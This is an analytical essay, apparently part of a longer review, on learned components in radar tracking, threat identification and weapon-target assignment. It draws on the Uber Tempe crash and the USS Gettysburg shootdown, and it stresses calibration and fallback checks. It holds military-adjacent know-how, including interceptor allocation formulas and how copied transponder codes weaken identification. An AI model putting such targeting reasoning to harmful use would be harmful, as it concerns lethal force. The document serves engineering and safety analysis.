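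*Transformer Based Multi-Target Bernoulli Tracking for Maritime Radar* (2025) put a transformer, the type of network behind language models, in front of a conventional tracker to follow ships amid sea clutter. In every scenario, the combination outperformed the methods it was compared with. The paper leaves closely spaced targets and shorter computing times to future work, though a large attack would bring both problems at once.

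A fixed mask can remove radar clutter that stays in one place, without a neural network. *A Scalable Hybrid Track-Before-Detect Tracking System* (2025) uses a mask computed in advance from a large archive of radar images to remove echoes from land, dykes and buoys. Engineers can check such a mask against a map.

Gan and colleagues also tested their untrained tracker against RadarGNN, a neural network that detects moving objects, on radar recordings from a car. On a laptop processor, the tracker took 0.86 seconds to process each second of data and RadarGNN took about 5.1, although RadarGNN would run much faster on a graphics processor. On F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines false alarms and misses, the tracker reached 0.77 and RadarGNN reached 0.75 at its best setting. At its standard setting, RadarGNN produced more false alarms than the tracker but missed fewer objects, partly because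 the tracker reports a moving object only after two or three quarter-second frames show movement. At 50 km/h, a car travels about ten metres in three frames, which is a long way if a pedestrian has just stepped into the road.

### Learned association

*Causal Neural Set Filtering for Online Multi-Target Tracking* (Liu and Dai, 2026) trains a network to match detections to tracks by scoring every pair. A fixed mathematical procedure then adjusts the scores so they add up to one for each track and for each detection, including the options "no match" and "new object or clutter". A step modelled on the Kalman filter then updates the tracks, with a limit on how far the network can change the gain.

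The test used simulated scenes with at most 16 objects at ten frames a second, which leaves 100 ms to process each frame. GOSPA is an error score that combines position errors with penalties for missed and false objects. The track-level version also penalises changes of identity. Lower is better for both.

| Tracker | GOSPA | Track-level GOSPA | Milliseconds per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-hypothesis tracking | 1.585 | 1.676 | 89 |
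| δ-GLMB (classical, multiple hypotheses) | 1.094 | 1.251 | 1,615 |
| PMBM (classical, multiple hypotheses) | 1.066 | 1.179 | 81 |
| Track-MT3 (earlier neural network) | 1.093 | 1.443 | 117 |
| Liu and Dai's tracker | 0.882 | 1.004 | 31 |

The new tracker was the most accurate and the fastest, even though the classical trackers had the true noise and clutter values for each scene. However, it had trained on simulations from the same three settings as the test, so the test involved no distribution shift. In the densest setting, it was only slightly more accurate than the older network and missed slightly more objects.

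Much of its accuracy comes from the handwritten part. When Liu and Dai removed the procedure that stops several tracks from claiming the same detection, the penalty for false objects in the densest setting rose from 0.246 to 1.325.

The learned tracker's main reported limitation is prolonged ambiguity. Suppose two aircraft cross and one track has two plausible positions 400 metres apart. Multiple-hypothesis tracking can keep both until a later detection shows which is right. The learned tracker keeps only a single average, which may lie halfway between them, where there is no aircraft. It reports a larger uncertainty but no longer retains the two possible positions.

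Other designs give the network a smaller role. *CAMELTrack* (2025) uses a network only for the association step of an otherwise ordinary video tracker, and outperforms both handwritten matching rules and fully learned trackers on five benchmarks. *Attention-Bayesian Hybrid Approach to Modular Multiple Particle Tracking* (2025) uses a network only to discard unlikely pairings, and a conventional filter does the tracking. Discarding a correct pairing has the same effect as setting a gate too narrow, so it is important to know how often the network does this.

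### Learned filters

The Kalman filter has the smallest possible average squared error if motion and measurements are linear and the noise is Gaussian with known variances. Real sensors rarely meet these conditions. KalmanNet, a 2022 design, keeps the filter's prediction and update but uses a neural network to compute the gain. *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues, 2026) adapts it for cars, with separate network modules for radar, lidar and camera.

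On the nuScenes road recordings, the learned filter's average position error along one axis was 2.13 metres, compared with 4.35 for a conventional filter designed for driving and 6.38 for one that adapts its noise settings. The median errors were 0.26, 0.26 and 0.38 metres respectively. The learned filter was therefore typically no more accurate than the driving filter, but it made fewer of the very large errors that push a correct detection outside the gate.

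Mehrfard and colleagues did not tune the conventional filters closely to the data, which favours the learned filter in the comparison. They also used the objects' true outlines to group lidar points into detections, which spared all the filters much of the association problem. Their result tables give no latencies, but each track has its own filter, so the total running time of the filters would grow only in proportion to the number of tracks.

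Tuning probably explains why Saketos and Xiao reached a less favourable result for KalmanNet, which generally did worse than their tuned filters. They instead used a language model to propose changes to the code of the Kalman update, and an automatic search tested the changes and kept the best over 20 rounds. The resulting filter's error on simulated radar tracks was 12% lower than a tuned Kalman filter's in the hardest setting and 0.4% lower in the easiest. The language model runs before the filter goes into use, so the loop runs ordinary code that engineers can read and time.

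A filter's stated uncertainty matters as much as its estimate, because it sets the width of the next gate. If the stated uncertainty is right, 90% of errors fall within its predicted 90% range. On nuScenes, only 60% did for the learned filter, and 37% and 34% for the conventional ones, whose stated uncertainties were often far too small. The learned filter was better, but 60% is still too low to set gates from its stated uncertainty without further checks. *Recursive KalmanNet* (2025) reports a similar weakness in a related design. Accuracy stayed close to the optimal filter's when the measurement noise differed from training, but the stated uncertainties did not always match the actual errors.

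### Letting a network divide the radar's time

Every 2.5 seconds, the learned scheduler of Lu and colleagues sets how long the radar looks at each tracked object, and the remaining time goes to search. Training penalizes the network for uncertain tracks, undetected objects and time spent tracking. The weight of the tracking-time penalty rises when tracking exceeds its time budget and falls when it doesn't.

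In a simulation with up to five objects, the scheduler took an average of 6 seconds to start a track on a new object, compared with 10.5 seconds when tracking time was divided equally and 20.33 seconds with a conventional optimiser. Its tracking accuracy was about the same as the optimiser's. The scheduler took 1.9 ms per decision and the optimiser 5.4 ms, but this difference is irrelevant when decisions are 2.5 seconds apart.

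The network started faster because it gave unused tracking time back to search, while the conventional methods always reserved a fixed share of time for tracking, even with only one object. A handwritten rule could also do this, but the comparison did not include one. When the team reduced the search share to 10%, the optimiser tracked slightly better than the network but took much longer to find new objects.

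The simulated objects moved at no more than 2 m/s, about walking pace, so the 14-second difference between the two methods cannot be applied to missiles. The tracking budget also limits only the average over time, so the network may exceed it in any single interval and leave less time for searching. Failing to look for an object is the only error in the loop that produces no evidence. A minimum search time that the network cannot change would prevent tracking from crowding out the search.

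### The cheapest layer that meets the deadline

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Instinct, Slow Reason*, give a general rule for where each decision in a tracking system should go. Their system follows vehicles, ships and aircraft in satellite video. The satellite sees a scene for only 20 to 30 seconds, at ten frames a second. The best tracker settings, such as how confident a detection must be to start a track, vary from scene to scene, and engineers on the ground cannot adjust them in time. The rule is:

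*chosen layer = the cheapest layer whose latency is shorter than the decision's deadline and which meets the other requirements*

The other requirements are to work without labelled data on board, leave the detector unchanged and stay within the computer's processing and electrical power limits. These requirements don't address the harm a wrong setting could cause. Here, a wrong setting would make the system miss some vehicles, but in a defensive chain the rule would also need to specify what happens when the chosen layer is wrong.

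| Layer | When it acts | What it does | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | Every frame | Tracks objects with the current settings | 12 ms per tracker update |
| Skill | Once, after 25 frames | Chooses the settings | 33 ms (median), 61 ms (longest) |
| Agent | On unusual events or new missions | A language model interprets requests and flags odd scenes | 15.6–18.4 s per turn |
| Ground | Between passes | Trains and uploads new skills | Minutes to hours |

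The first three times were measured on a Jetson Xavier NX, a small embedded computer. Three trackers with different settings run side by side for the first 25 frames. A small learned ranking model then compares their output and selects one tracker for the rest of the scene. The choice takes effect 2.5 seconds into the observation.

He and colleagues measured the benefit with IDF1, a score out of 100 for how consistently a tracker keeps the right identity on each object. Compared with fixed settings, the system gained 2.82 points on average, or 2.66 when all its training images came from a different dataset. The best single setting for each task, chosen with the answers known, would have gained 3.10. One of the seven tasks, where the fixed settings were particularly bad, accounts for about half of the average gain. Most of the benefit came from choosing three good candidate settings in advance.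 The ranking model contributed little, since a handwritten rule that keeps whichever settings produce the most boxes came within 0.13 points of it.

The system keeps its choice for the rest of the scene. When the team let it choose again every 50 frames, the gain fell by about a point because each switch broke the identities of the tracked objects.

The language model stays outside this loop mainly because it is too slow. One turn takes more than six times the 2.5 seconds available, and by then most of the observation is over. Even on a workstation with a powerful graphics card, a larger model took 2.8 to 3.5 seconds per turn. Given the same evidence, a language model also chose slightly worse settings than the ranking model. When the choice depended on a language model calling a tool, models of 2 to 27 billion parameters called it in at most three of nine scenes. A clock therefore triggers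 the choice, and the language model has no tool that could change the settings. He and colleagues swapped in fifteen language models, and the chosen settings stayed the same every time. Engineers could therefore replace the language model without retesting the tracker.

The timing evidence for the fast layers is less complete. The test on the embedded computer replayed stored detections, so it left out the time the detector needs for each frame. The three parallel trackers alone used up to 2.07 of the 2.5 seconds, on three processor cores. The 61 ms is the longest time measured in 83 scenes, and the worst-case execution time could be longer.

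## Deciding what a tracked object is

A track shows where an object is and how it is moving, but not what it is. Before anyone can respond, a person or a machine has to decide whether the object is a missile, a friendly jet or an airliner.

The tracker already supplies the object's motion, which rules out some identities. No airliner flies at 900 m/s, for example, but an airliner, a fighter and many cruise missiles can all fly at 250 m/s. The sensor signature, which is the strength and pattern of a radar echo or the shape in a camera image, reveals more about the object's size and build. Aircraft also carry transponders that answer radio queries with a code, and controllers can compare a track with the flight plans they hold.

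Kevin Eyer, a retired US Navy captain who commanded three cruisers, describes the military versions in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. Mode 5 of the Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) system sends a coded query that only friendly units can answer. A cruiser's missile system sends this query automatically before firing and will not fire if it receives a valid reply. Friendly aircraft also transmit their identity and position over a data link called Link 16.

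Handwritten rules work well for coded replies, which either match or don't. Signatures are much harder to capture in rules because an echo changes with angle, distance and weather. A learned classifier is attractive here because it can learn these variations from recorded examples, combine many weak cues and return a result in milliseconds.

Each new piece of evidence should change the odds that an object is hostile as follows:

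*new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if hostile ÷ chance of this evidence if harmless)*

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose missiles never answer an IFF query and 1% of friendly aircraft fail to answer. Silence then multiplies the odds that the object is a missile by 100. But if the ship's own equipment misses 30% of friendly replies, silence multiplies those odds by only about 3. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will give silence about 30 times too much weight.

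### One alarm in six

Suppose a radar is following 1,000 objects, of which 2 are hostile. A classifier flags 99% of hostile objects and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On average, it produces these results:

| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.98 | 9.98 | 11.96 |
| Not flagged | 0.02 | 988.02 | 988.04 |

Harmless objects outnumber hostile ones by 499 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms, and only about one alarm in six is right. The classifier is still useful because an object it doesn't flag has only about one chance in 49,000 of being hostile.

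Catching every hostile object instead of 99% would hardly change the share of alarms that are correct, but cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to two in three. The share of objects that are hostile matters just as much. If 2 objects out of 20 are hostile, 92% of the original classifier's alarms are correct.

The mix of examples in the training data can therefore make the confidence figure passed to the next step misleading. Recordings of hostile objects are rare, so developers may train on equal numbers of hostile and harmless examples. An alarm is right 99% of the time on that mix, so the classifier will report 99% confidence for an object whose real chance of being hostile is 17%. Engineers can correct the figure by multiplying the odds by the real ratio of hostile to harmless objects, but somebody has to estimate that ratio, and it changes when an attack begins.

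### Waiting for another look

When most first alarms are wrong, the obvious remedy is to look again. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald invented in the 1940s, gives a rule for how long to continue. It multiplies the likelihood ratios of successive looks and compares the result with two thresholds:

*declare hostile when the ratio reaches (1 − β) ÷ α*

*declare harmless when the ratio falls to β ÷ (1 − α)*

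Here α is the acceptable chance of calling a harmless object hostile, and β is the acceptable chance of calling a hostile object harmless. If the result falls between the thresholds, the test takes another look. *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy* (Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues, 2020) explains that when the looks are independent, the test needs the fewest looks on average of any test that meets the chosen error limits.

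Suppose a radar looks at an object every two seconds, and a classifier calls the echo "missile-like" in 80% of looks at a missile and 20% of looks at an aircraft. A missile-like look multiplies the ratio by 4, and any other look divides it by 4. If α and β are both 1%, the thresholds are 99 and 1/99. A run might go like this:

| Look | Missile-like? | Ratio so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 4 | Look again |
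| 2 | Yes | 16 | Look again |
| 3 | No | 4 | Look again |
| 4 | Yes | 16 | Look again |
| 5 | Yes | 64 | Look again |
| 6 | Yes | 256 | Hostile |

The single contrary look made the test two looks longer. On average, the test takes between six and seven looks, or about 13 seconds, to identify a missile.

These thresholds don't account for how rare hostile objects are. For 99% of alarms to be right when 2 objects in 1,000 are hostile, α has to fall to about 1 in 50,000, which raises the upper threshold to 49,500. Identifying a missile then takes about 13 looks on average, or 26 seconds. Clearing an aircraft still takes about seven looks, because the lower threshold hardly changes.

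The ship in the earlier example had about 65 seconds to decide about the slower object, which is usually enough for the stricter test. It had about 14 seconds for the faster one, enough for roughly seven looks. Even if all seven were missile-like, the ratio would reach only 16,384, which is too low for the stricter test. The looser test would identify about two-thirds of missiles in that time, but with more false alarms.

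A more accurate classifier would help far more than a faster one. If each look were right 95% of the time instead of 80%, the stricter test would need only four or five looks to identify a missile, which would take about nine seconds. This is the best argument for using a learned classifier here, provided it is still right 95% of the time in real conditions.

A deadline also changes the rule. According to *CC-AOS* (2026), which introduces a method for learning when to stop observing, the value of another observation depends on how much time remains. Suppose the ratio is so high that one contrary observation would not change the decision. If there is time for only one more, waiting gains nothing, but if there is time for ten, they could still reveal a mistake. Engineers can calculate the best rule by working backwards from the deadline, comparing the expected loss from deciding now with the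 expected loss from waiting at each stage. If time runs out while the ratio is still between the thresholds, the system falls back on its default.

### When frames repeat each other

Multiplying the ratios is only correct if every look adds new evidence. Suppose the classifier mistakes a jet for a missile from 20% of viewing angles, and the jet flies a steady course, so the angle hardly changes. If the first look is wrong, the next three will probably be wrong too. The ratio goes from 4 to 16, 64 and 256, and the test classifies the jet as hostile after four looks, which take about an eighth of a second with a camera running at 30 frames a second. The error limit was 1%, but the real error rate is close to 20%.

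For evidence with the same correlation ρ between every pair of frames, a simple formula shows how much *n* frames are worth:

*equivalent independent frames = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)*

Ten frames with a correlation of 0.5 carry as much information as 1.8 independent frames, and a thousand carry as much as just under two. A system that treats all ten as independent will report far more certainty than the frames justify.

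Ebihara and colleagues call the independence assumption too crude for data such as video. Wald's error limits can still hold for related frames, but only if the likelihood ratio accounts for the relationship. They trained a neural network to estimate that ratio from short, overlapping groups of frames. Their method adds the evidence from each group and subtracts the evidence in the overlaps, so it counts shared information only once. On three video datasets, it was more accurate than the other classifiers in the comparison and used fewer frames.

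The network accounts for relationships only within a chosen number of frames, so it could still misclassify a jet that keeps the same angle for a minute. The experiments also treated both answers as equally likely beforehand, but air defence would need different starting odds, which the method accepts. A second kind of sensor will often add more information than another hundred frames from the first, because a camera and a radar are less likely to produce the same error.

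### High confidence in the wrong answer

A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. Checking this requires known answers, which developers have for test data but not for echoes arriving in use.

One shortcut is to estimate the classifier's accuracy from its average confidence. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) explains that this depends on good calibration, and that detectors tend to become overconfident when echoes differ from the training data. The estimate is therefore least reliable when conditions have changed, which is when engineers most need it. Counting how many outputs exceed a confidence threshold is less sensitive to extreme values. But engineers generally cannot determine a detector's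 true accuracy from unlabelled echoes and its own outputs unless they can assume something about how conditions have changed.

Correcting for the mix of objects doesn't solve this problem either, because it assumes that missiles and aircraft still look as they did in training. New clutter or different sensing conditions can change how they look.

Objects missing from the training data cause a related failure. A classifier trained on ten types of aircraft has to divide 100% confidence among those ten, so it may give an eleventh type one of the ten labels with 99% confidence. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) measured this with photographs of unfamiliar objects that resembled familiar ones. The table covers the unfamiliar objects that received at least 99% confidence and shows what share of them each method accepted as familiar.

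| Photographs | Using confidence alone | Using the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 71% | 30% |
| Aircraft | 100% | 3% |
| Difficult everyday images | 100% | 47% |

The figures of 100% arise because a rule that accepts every confident answer also accepts every confident mistake. They show that raising the confidence threshold is a poor defence against such mistakes. When both methods were set to keep the same share of familiar objects, the new method rejected 375 of 388 unfamiliar aircraft that the confidence rule had accepted with high confidence. On the difficult images, however, the new method still accepted almost half of the most confident mistakes. The tests also used photographs, so they do not show how well the method would work on radar echoes.

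Deception is harder to deal with because an opponent can choose to look familiar. Suppose 99% of civilian aircraft send a valid transponder code and only 0.1% of hostile ones do. A valid code then divides the odds that an object is hostile by 990. If half of the hostile aircraft start copying civilian codes, a valid code divides the odds by only about 2. Data from before the change would not reveal the problem, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs would not flag a good copy. A coded military reply stays useful longer because it is much harder to copy.

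### Five seconds in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the final seconds from the car's data. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h).

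| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately along that lane and nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
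| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system detected the pedestrian early and tracked her until the crash. But each time it reclassified her, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. It treated anything classified as "other" as stationary, and it expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to follow that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

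The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It delayed braking for one second because Uber, concerned about false alarms, had designed it to do so. By then, the system could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and its designers had not allowed it to brake hard only to reduce the force of an impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds, began steering 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

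Based on the NTSB figures, the car needed an estimated 42 metres to stop, given the system's limits on braking force and on how quickly that force could build up. The deadline to start braking was therefore about 2.2 seconds before impact. The system first detected the object 3.4 seconds before that deadline, which was early enough, but it lost the time because it kept restarting its prediction.

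The changing classifications are typical of a learned classifier, but the NTSB's list of causes does not mention machine learning. The agency named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. Several other faults were ordinary design decisions. People chose to discard an object's history when its classification changed, treat objects classified as "other" as stationary, delay braking, and switch off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep the object's history.

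### Two missiles over the Red Sea

On the night of 21 December 2024 UTC (22 December local time), the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18 jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman.

The ship's means of recognising friendly aircraft had been failing for some time. Shukla's *Anatomy of a Fratricide* reports that the ship's log recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 IFF failures a day in the preceding week. There were five more failures and resets in the five hours before the shootdown, and the crew did not report them to the strike group. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16 was down from about 18:00 until just after 21:00.

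Yemen's Houthi forces were attacking the group at the time. The group had shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, according to a US official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. On Gettysburg, observers believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets were tagged "unknown". TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had also reduced its radar coverage for a helicopter landing until shortly before it fired.

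According to Shukla, the ship detected two incoming tracks at 23:23 and fired the first missile at 23:24. It fired at the second jet about 40 seconds later. Air Force Times reports that both launches occurred between 23:25 and 23:26. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile struck, and the second missile passed just behind the other jet. At 23:25, the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on what others had identified as a missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

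The case also shows how missing evidence can mislead people. Those on duty did not know that the IFF system was faulty, so a missing friendly reply would have seemed much more significant than it was. The same fault can also cause a missing Link 16 position, which might then be mistaken for separate confirmation. Eyer, writing before the Navy published its findings, described software faults on the ship that delayed IFF, Link 16 and electronic-warfare messages. A Navy officer later told TWZ that a software problem affecting IFF had appeared across the fleet. The belief that every friendly aircraft had landed made matters worse by almost ruling out the correct answer before the crew considered any other evidence.

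Neither U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) nor TWZ's detailed account mentions a learned component. The Navy blamed too little joint training, failure to challenge mistakes forcefully, and poor cohesion across the group. The investigation found that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him. It also concluded that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

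A learned classifier could have made the same mistake if it had received the same incomplete messages without any warning of the faults. It might have given more weight to the jets' speed and approach to the carrier, but only if its developers had trained and tested it with missing replies. US Patriot batteries had also shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, so such cases were available to learn from.

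### What the next step should receive

If identification passes on only a label, such as "hostile", the next step cannot tell a 51% chance from a 99% chance. It needs the probability because the right threshold depends on the harm that each kind of mistake would do:

*act when the probability is above A ÷ (A + B)*

Here A is the harm from acting when there is no threat, and B is the harm from failing to act when there is one. If needless braking does a hundredth of the harm of hitting a pedestrian, a car should brake when the chance of a collision is above about 1%. If shooting down a friendly jet is as bad as being hit by a missile, a ship should not fire when the chance that the object is a threat is below 50%. A 17% chance of a threat therefore justifies braking but not firing. These thresholds work only if the probabilities are calibrated for the conditions in which the system operates.

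Probabilities for a fixed list of objects are still not enough, because they don't cover objects outside the list. The classifier should be able to answer "unknown", and the next step should handle that answer suitably. Uber's car and Gettysburg's crew both had such a category. The car treated an "other" object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the way. On the ship, "unknown" was close to "hostile", because the rules during an attack, as Station HYPO describes them, required defending ships to destroy anything they had not positively identified as friendly.

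The best output is a probability for each known type and for "unknown", along with the age of the evidence and a list of any sensors that are not working. An "unknown" result should prompt the system to seek a different kind of evidence while there is time. A car can also brake gently in the meantime, because this does little harm and is reversible, whereas a ship cannot undo a mistaken missile strike. The track should keep the object's position, speed and history whatever label the classifier assigns, so that the system never loses what it knows about where the object is going.

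## Matching defenders to threats with learned recommendations

Once a crew knows which tracks are probably hostile, it has to decide which defender to use against which threat. A defender is anything that can stop a threat, such as an interceptor, a gun or a jammer. A defender used against one threat is unavailable for the others, and when there are many threats, software can compare the possible assignments far faster than people can.

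Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, give the standard version, which looks for the plan with the smallest expected loss:

*expected loss = sum over all threats of [value at risk × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …]*

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances that each defender assigned to a threat stops it. Multiplying the chances of failure assumes that the defenders succeed or fail independently. The standard version also uses every defender exactly once, so it cannot hold any back. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) allows defenders to go unused and adds a penalty for each one used.

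### A sensible plan that loses more

Suppose threat A is heading for something worth 10 units and threat B for something worth 6. Defender 1 has a 90% chance of stopping A and an 80% chance of stopping B. Defender 2 has a 70% chance against A but only 20% against B.

| Plan | Expected loss from A | Expected loss from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against A, 2 against B | 1.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 1 against B, 2 against A | 3.0 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
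| Both against A | 0.3 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Both against B | 10.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 |

A learned model might propose the first plan, which sends the best defender against the most dangerous threat. The plan breaks no rule, but its expected loss is 38% higher than the second plan's because it leaves threat B to defender 2, which is almost useless against it. Defender 1 is nearly as good against B as against A.

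A solver can find the best of four plans by trying them all. Twenty defenders and twenty threats allow about 10²⁶ plans, so exact solvers need methods that avoid trying every one. According to Pytlak and colleagues, solving the formula directly takes at least several tens of minutes with 200 weapons and 200 targets, but recent exact methods can handle more than 10,000 of each. Size alone is no longer a good reason to use a learned model.

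The problem is harder when new threats keep arriving and the crew can see the result of one shot before firing the next. A perfect policy would have to cover every possible set of surviving threats, and 50 threats have about 10¹⁵ such sets. Pytlak and colleagues instead re-solve the problem at each stage with the latest information. A model trained on many simulated attacks might do better if it has learned which early choices lead to better results later.

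### Propose, check and fall back

One way to use a learned model here is to let it propose a plan and have ordinary code check the plan against hard constraints. A conventional solver prepares a second plan in case the proposal fails the check or arrives late. Engineers can read and test the checking code, but every check relies on information from elsewhere:

| Constraint | What the code compares | What it takes for granted |
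|---|---|---|
| Protected zones | The expected interception point with a map of forbidden areas | The track's position and speed |
| Stock | The number of shots planned with the number left | An up-to-date count |
| Timing | The defender's flight time with the time remaining | The threat's future path |
| Restricted objects | Each planned target with a no-fire list | The object's identity |

The proposal has to arrive early enough to leave time for the check:

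*latest useful arrival = deadline − checking time − time to release a plan*

Falling back on the solver's plan when the model's proposal fails only works if the solver starts at the same time as the model and the solver's plan has already passed the same check. If the solver starts after the proposal has failed, its running time and a second check also have to fit before the deadline. The code should check both plans against the latest tracks, because an object at 900 m/s travels 1.8 km while a model takes two seconds to reply.

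A learned model can determine the released plan even when a solver is on standby. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems*, classify systems by which component determines the content of the released plan. If the checking code can only accept or reject a proposal, that component is the learned model. In the example above, such a system would release the first plan and lose 5.8 units on average, even though the solver had a better plan ready.

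The system could instead score both plans with the formula and release the better one. But then the model helps only when the solver has run out of time or had to use a shortcut. If the model has learned something useful that the formula leaves out, this comparison may reject its plan for the wrong reason. Designers therefore have to decide what they expect the model to add before they choose a check.

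### Errors that pass every check

Suppose defender 2's real chance of stopping A is 30%, and the 70% estimate came from trials against a slower missile. The solver's "best" plan then has an expected loss of 8.2, while the learned proposal's is still 5.8. The code cannot detect the error because the solver, the model and the scoring formula all use the wrong figure.

Assuming that defenders fail independently can cause a similar error. Two defenders that each have a 70% chance of success will both fail 9% of the time if their failures are independent. If they always fail for the same reason, such as a decoy that fools both, both will fail 30% of the time.

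Misidentifying a track is more serious. If B is really an airliner, the formula counts shooting it down as a success, and the plan it rates highest uses the defender with an 80% chance of hitting it. The check for restricted objects passes because the track is labelled "hostile". Agreement between the model and the solver wouldn't reveal the error, because both received the same label.

The formula can at least account for doubt about identity. Suppose B has a 50% chance of being an airliner, and hitting an airliner counts as a loss of 100 units. Sending defender 1 against B then adds 40 units to the expected loss. The best of the four plans is now to send both defenders against A, with an expected loss of 3.3, and to keep trying to identify B. As with the firing threshold, this works only if the probability is well calibrated.

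### Fifty drones and four weapons

Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, trained a neural network to choose targets by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions. The training took place in a simulator. In each simulated attack, four fixed weapons defended three zones, worth 2, 5 and 10 units, against 50 drones. Every 0.1 seconds, the network chose a drone for each weapon from noisy estimates of the drones' positions and explosive power.

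Over 500 attacks, the average damage was 40.7% of the maximum possible, 22% less than the 52.1% under a handwritten rule. The weapons also spent 67% of their time locked on to a target, compared with 53% under the rule. The study's performance measures don't include computing time, but a network with two layers of 64 units should need well under a millisecond.

The handwritten rule appears to be a weak baseline. It divides a drone's distance from each zone by the zone's value and radius, sums the results, adjusts the total for explosive power and ranks the drone with the lowest score first. Because of the division by value, a metre of distance from the least valuable zone counts ten times as much as a metre from the most valuable one, so the published formula gives priority to drones near the least valuable zone, which is the opposite of the intended effect. The rule also ignores the drones'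 speeds and ranks them identically for all four weapons. A corrected rule or a conventional solver might close much of the gap.

Palmas also prevented the network from choosing drones already out of action, which made training about ten times faster. Engineers can enforce other hard constraints in the same way, by removing forbidden options before the model chooses, though an independent check afterwards is still useful. Palmas intends the network to advise operators, but nobody could approve four target choices every tenth of a second, so people would have to approve something broader than individual targets.

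### A plan that may have been copied

Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini to assign ten interceptors to ten targets approaching three protected sites. Each prompt listed distances, closing speeds, threat levels and priorities. Code checked that the reply was correctly formatted and gave each interceptor exactly one target. It queried the model again if the reply was malformed, and switched to a conventional solver after repeated errors or a timeout.

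Replies took one to two seconds. In the earlier ship example, two seconds is about 3% of the decision time against the slower object and 14% against the faster one. A second query doubles both percentages.

The interceptors stopped all ten targets within 290 simulated seconds. Conventional solvers performed similarly, so the experiment shows no improvement from using a language model. The scenario left no room for improvement, even with a more capable model.

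It is also unclear how much the language model contributed. The procedure starts from a conventional solver's plan or a random one. Every later prompt contains the previous plan and an instruction to keep it unless a change is clearly better. The targets did not manoeuvre, so a good first plan would have stayed good. If the run started from the solver's plan, a program that kept reusing that plan might have done just as well.

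A format check can miss a mismatch between a reply's explanation and its plan. In one example from the paper, the explanation describes new assignments for interceptors 4 and 8, but the plan is identical to the previous one. The checking code also changes out-of-range target numbers to the nearest permitted number. If the model assigned an interceptor to a nonexistent target 12, the code would send it after target 10. Rejecting the reply and using the solver's plan would be safer.

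### Guarantees and their conditions

Simple rules can come with mathematical guarantees. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, study a defence that fires a fixed number of shots per round and learns after each round which threats remain. One rule, dividing the shots as evenly as possible, is optimal when all threats are equally hard to stop. It needs no estimates of hit probability, so errors in them cannot affect it. In small test cases where some threats were harder to stop than others, the rule's average shortfall from the optimum was at most 15%.

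Another rule gives each successive shot to the threat most likely to survive the shots already assigned to it. Suppose there are four shots and two threats, and a single shot fails 80% of the time against the harder threat and 50% of the time against the easier one. Each threat receives one of the first two shots. The third goes to the harder threat, which has an 80% chance of surviving its first shot. The fourth also goes to the harder threat, because it still has a 64% chance of surviving two shots, compared with 50% for the easier threat after one.

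Chen and colleagues prove that this rule always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible expected number of useful shots. A shot is useful if no earlier shot has already stopped the threat it is assigned to. In tests, the rule usually came within about 1% of the optimum.

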